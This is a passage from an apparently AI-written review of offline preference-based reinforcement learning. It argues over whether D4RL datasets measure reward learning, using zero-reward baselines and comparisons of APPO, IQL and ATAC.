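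The argument for using these data with APPO also has a gap. Choi and colleagues showed that wrong rewards fail with IQL, which has only a weak tendency to stay within the data. But APPO borrows its adversarial training from algorithms such as ATAC, which often does well with a zero reward. The main comparison has no zero-reward run of APPO, so its scores can't show how much APPO learned from the labels. In one experiment, APPO did better with 100 comparisons than IQL did with the true reward. A zero-reward run would show whether APPO learned a lot from those comparisons or needed very little from them.

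In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on exploratory recordings, which contain many kinds of behaviour and don't single out one as the goal. Performance on these recordings should therefore also depend on the reward. DPPO did worse than OPRL there too.

D4RL is still widely used. Tu and colleagues relied mainly on its locomotion datasets in 2024, and Zhou and Biyik used it in 2026. Younis and colleagues' newer hopper datasets have the same problem, because even training on the true reward beat behavior cloning by less than a point on them.

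### The case for keeping D4RL

Some D4RL datasets do need a reward, such as the two ball mazes and, for CQL, halfcheetah-random. Even some of the hopper data can be informative with the right algorithm. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC's best score with a wrong reward leaves 24 points for a learned reward to recover.

On hopper-medium, both IQL and ATAC did better with random rewards than with the true one, so there is no gap to recover. Averaging such a dataset with informative ones, as most papers do, mixes differences in reward learning with differences in how well methods imitate the data. Reporting each dataset separately, with its zero-reward score, would avoid this without abandoning the collection.

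Shared datasets also let researchers compare a new method with years of published results. D4RL has far more human labels, from Kim and colleagues and from Yuan and colleagues' crowd workers. In the newer data, Choi and colleagues' human labels cover one task and come from one person. Switching to the newer data gives researchers a better test of whether the reward matters, but much less evidence about learning from people.

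D4RL scores are still valid measurements of the policies. Someone who wants a robot to walk may not care whether the controller learned from the labels or from the recordings. In practice, recordings often come from competent operators, and a method that works well on such data even with a poor reward has an advantage. Datasets chosen because wrong rewards fail on them may exaggerate how much reward quality matters in those applications.
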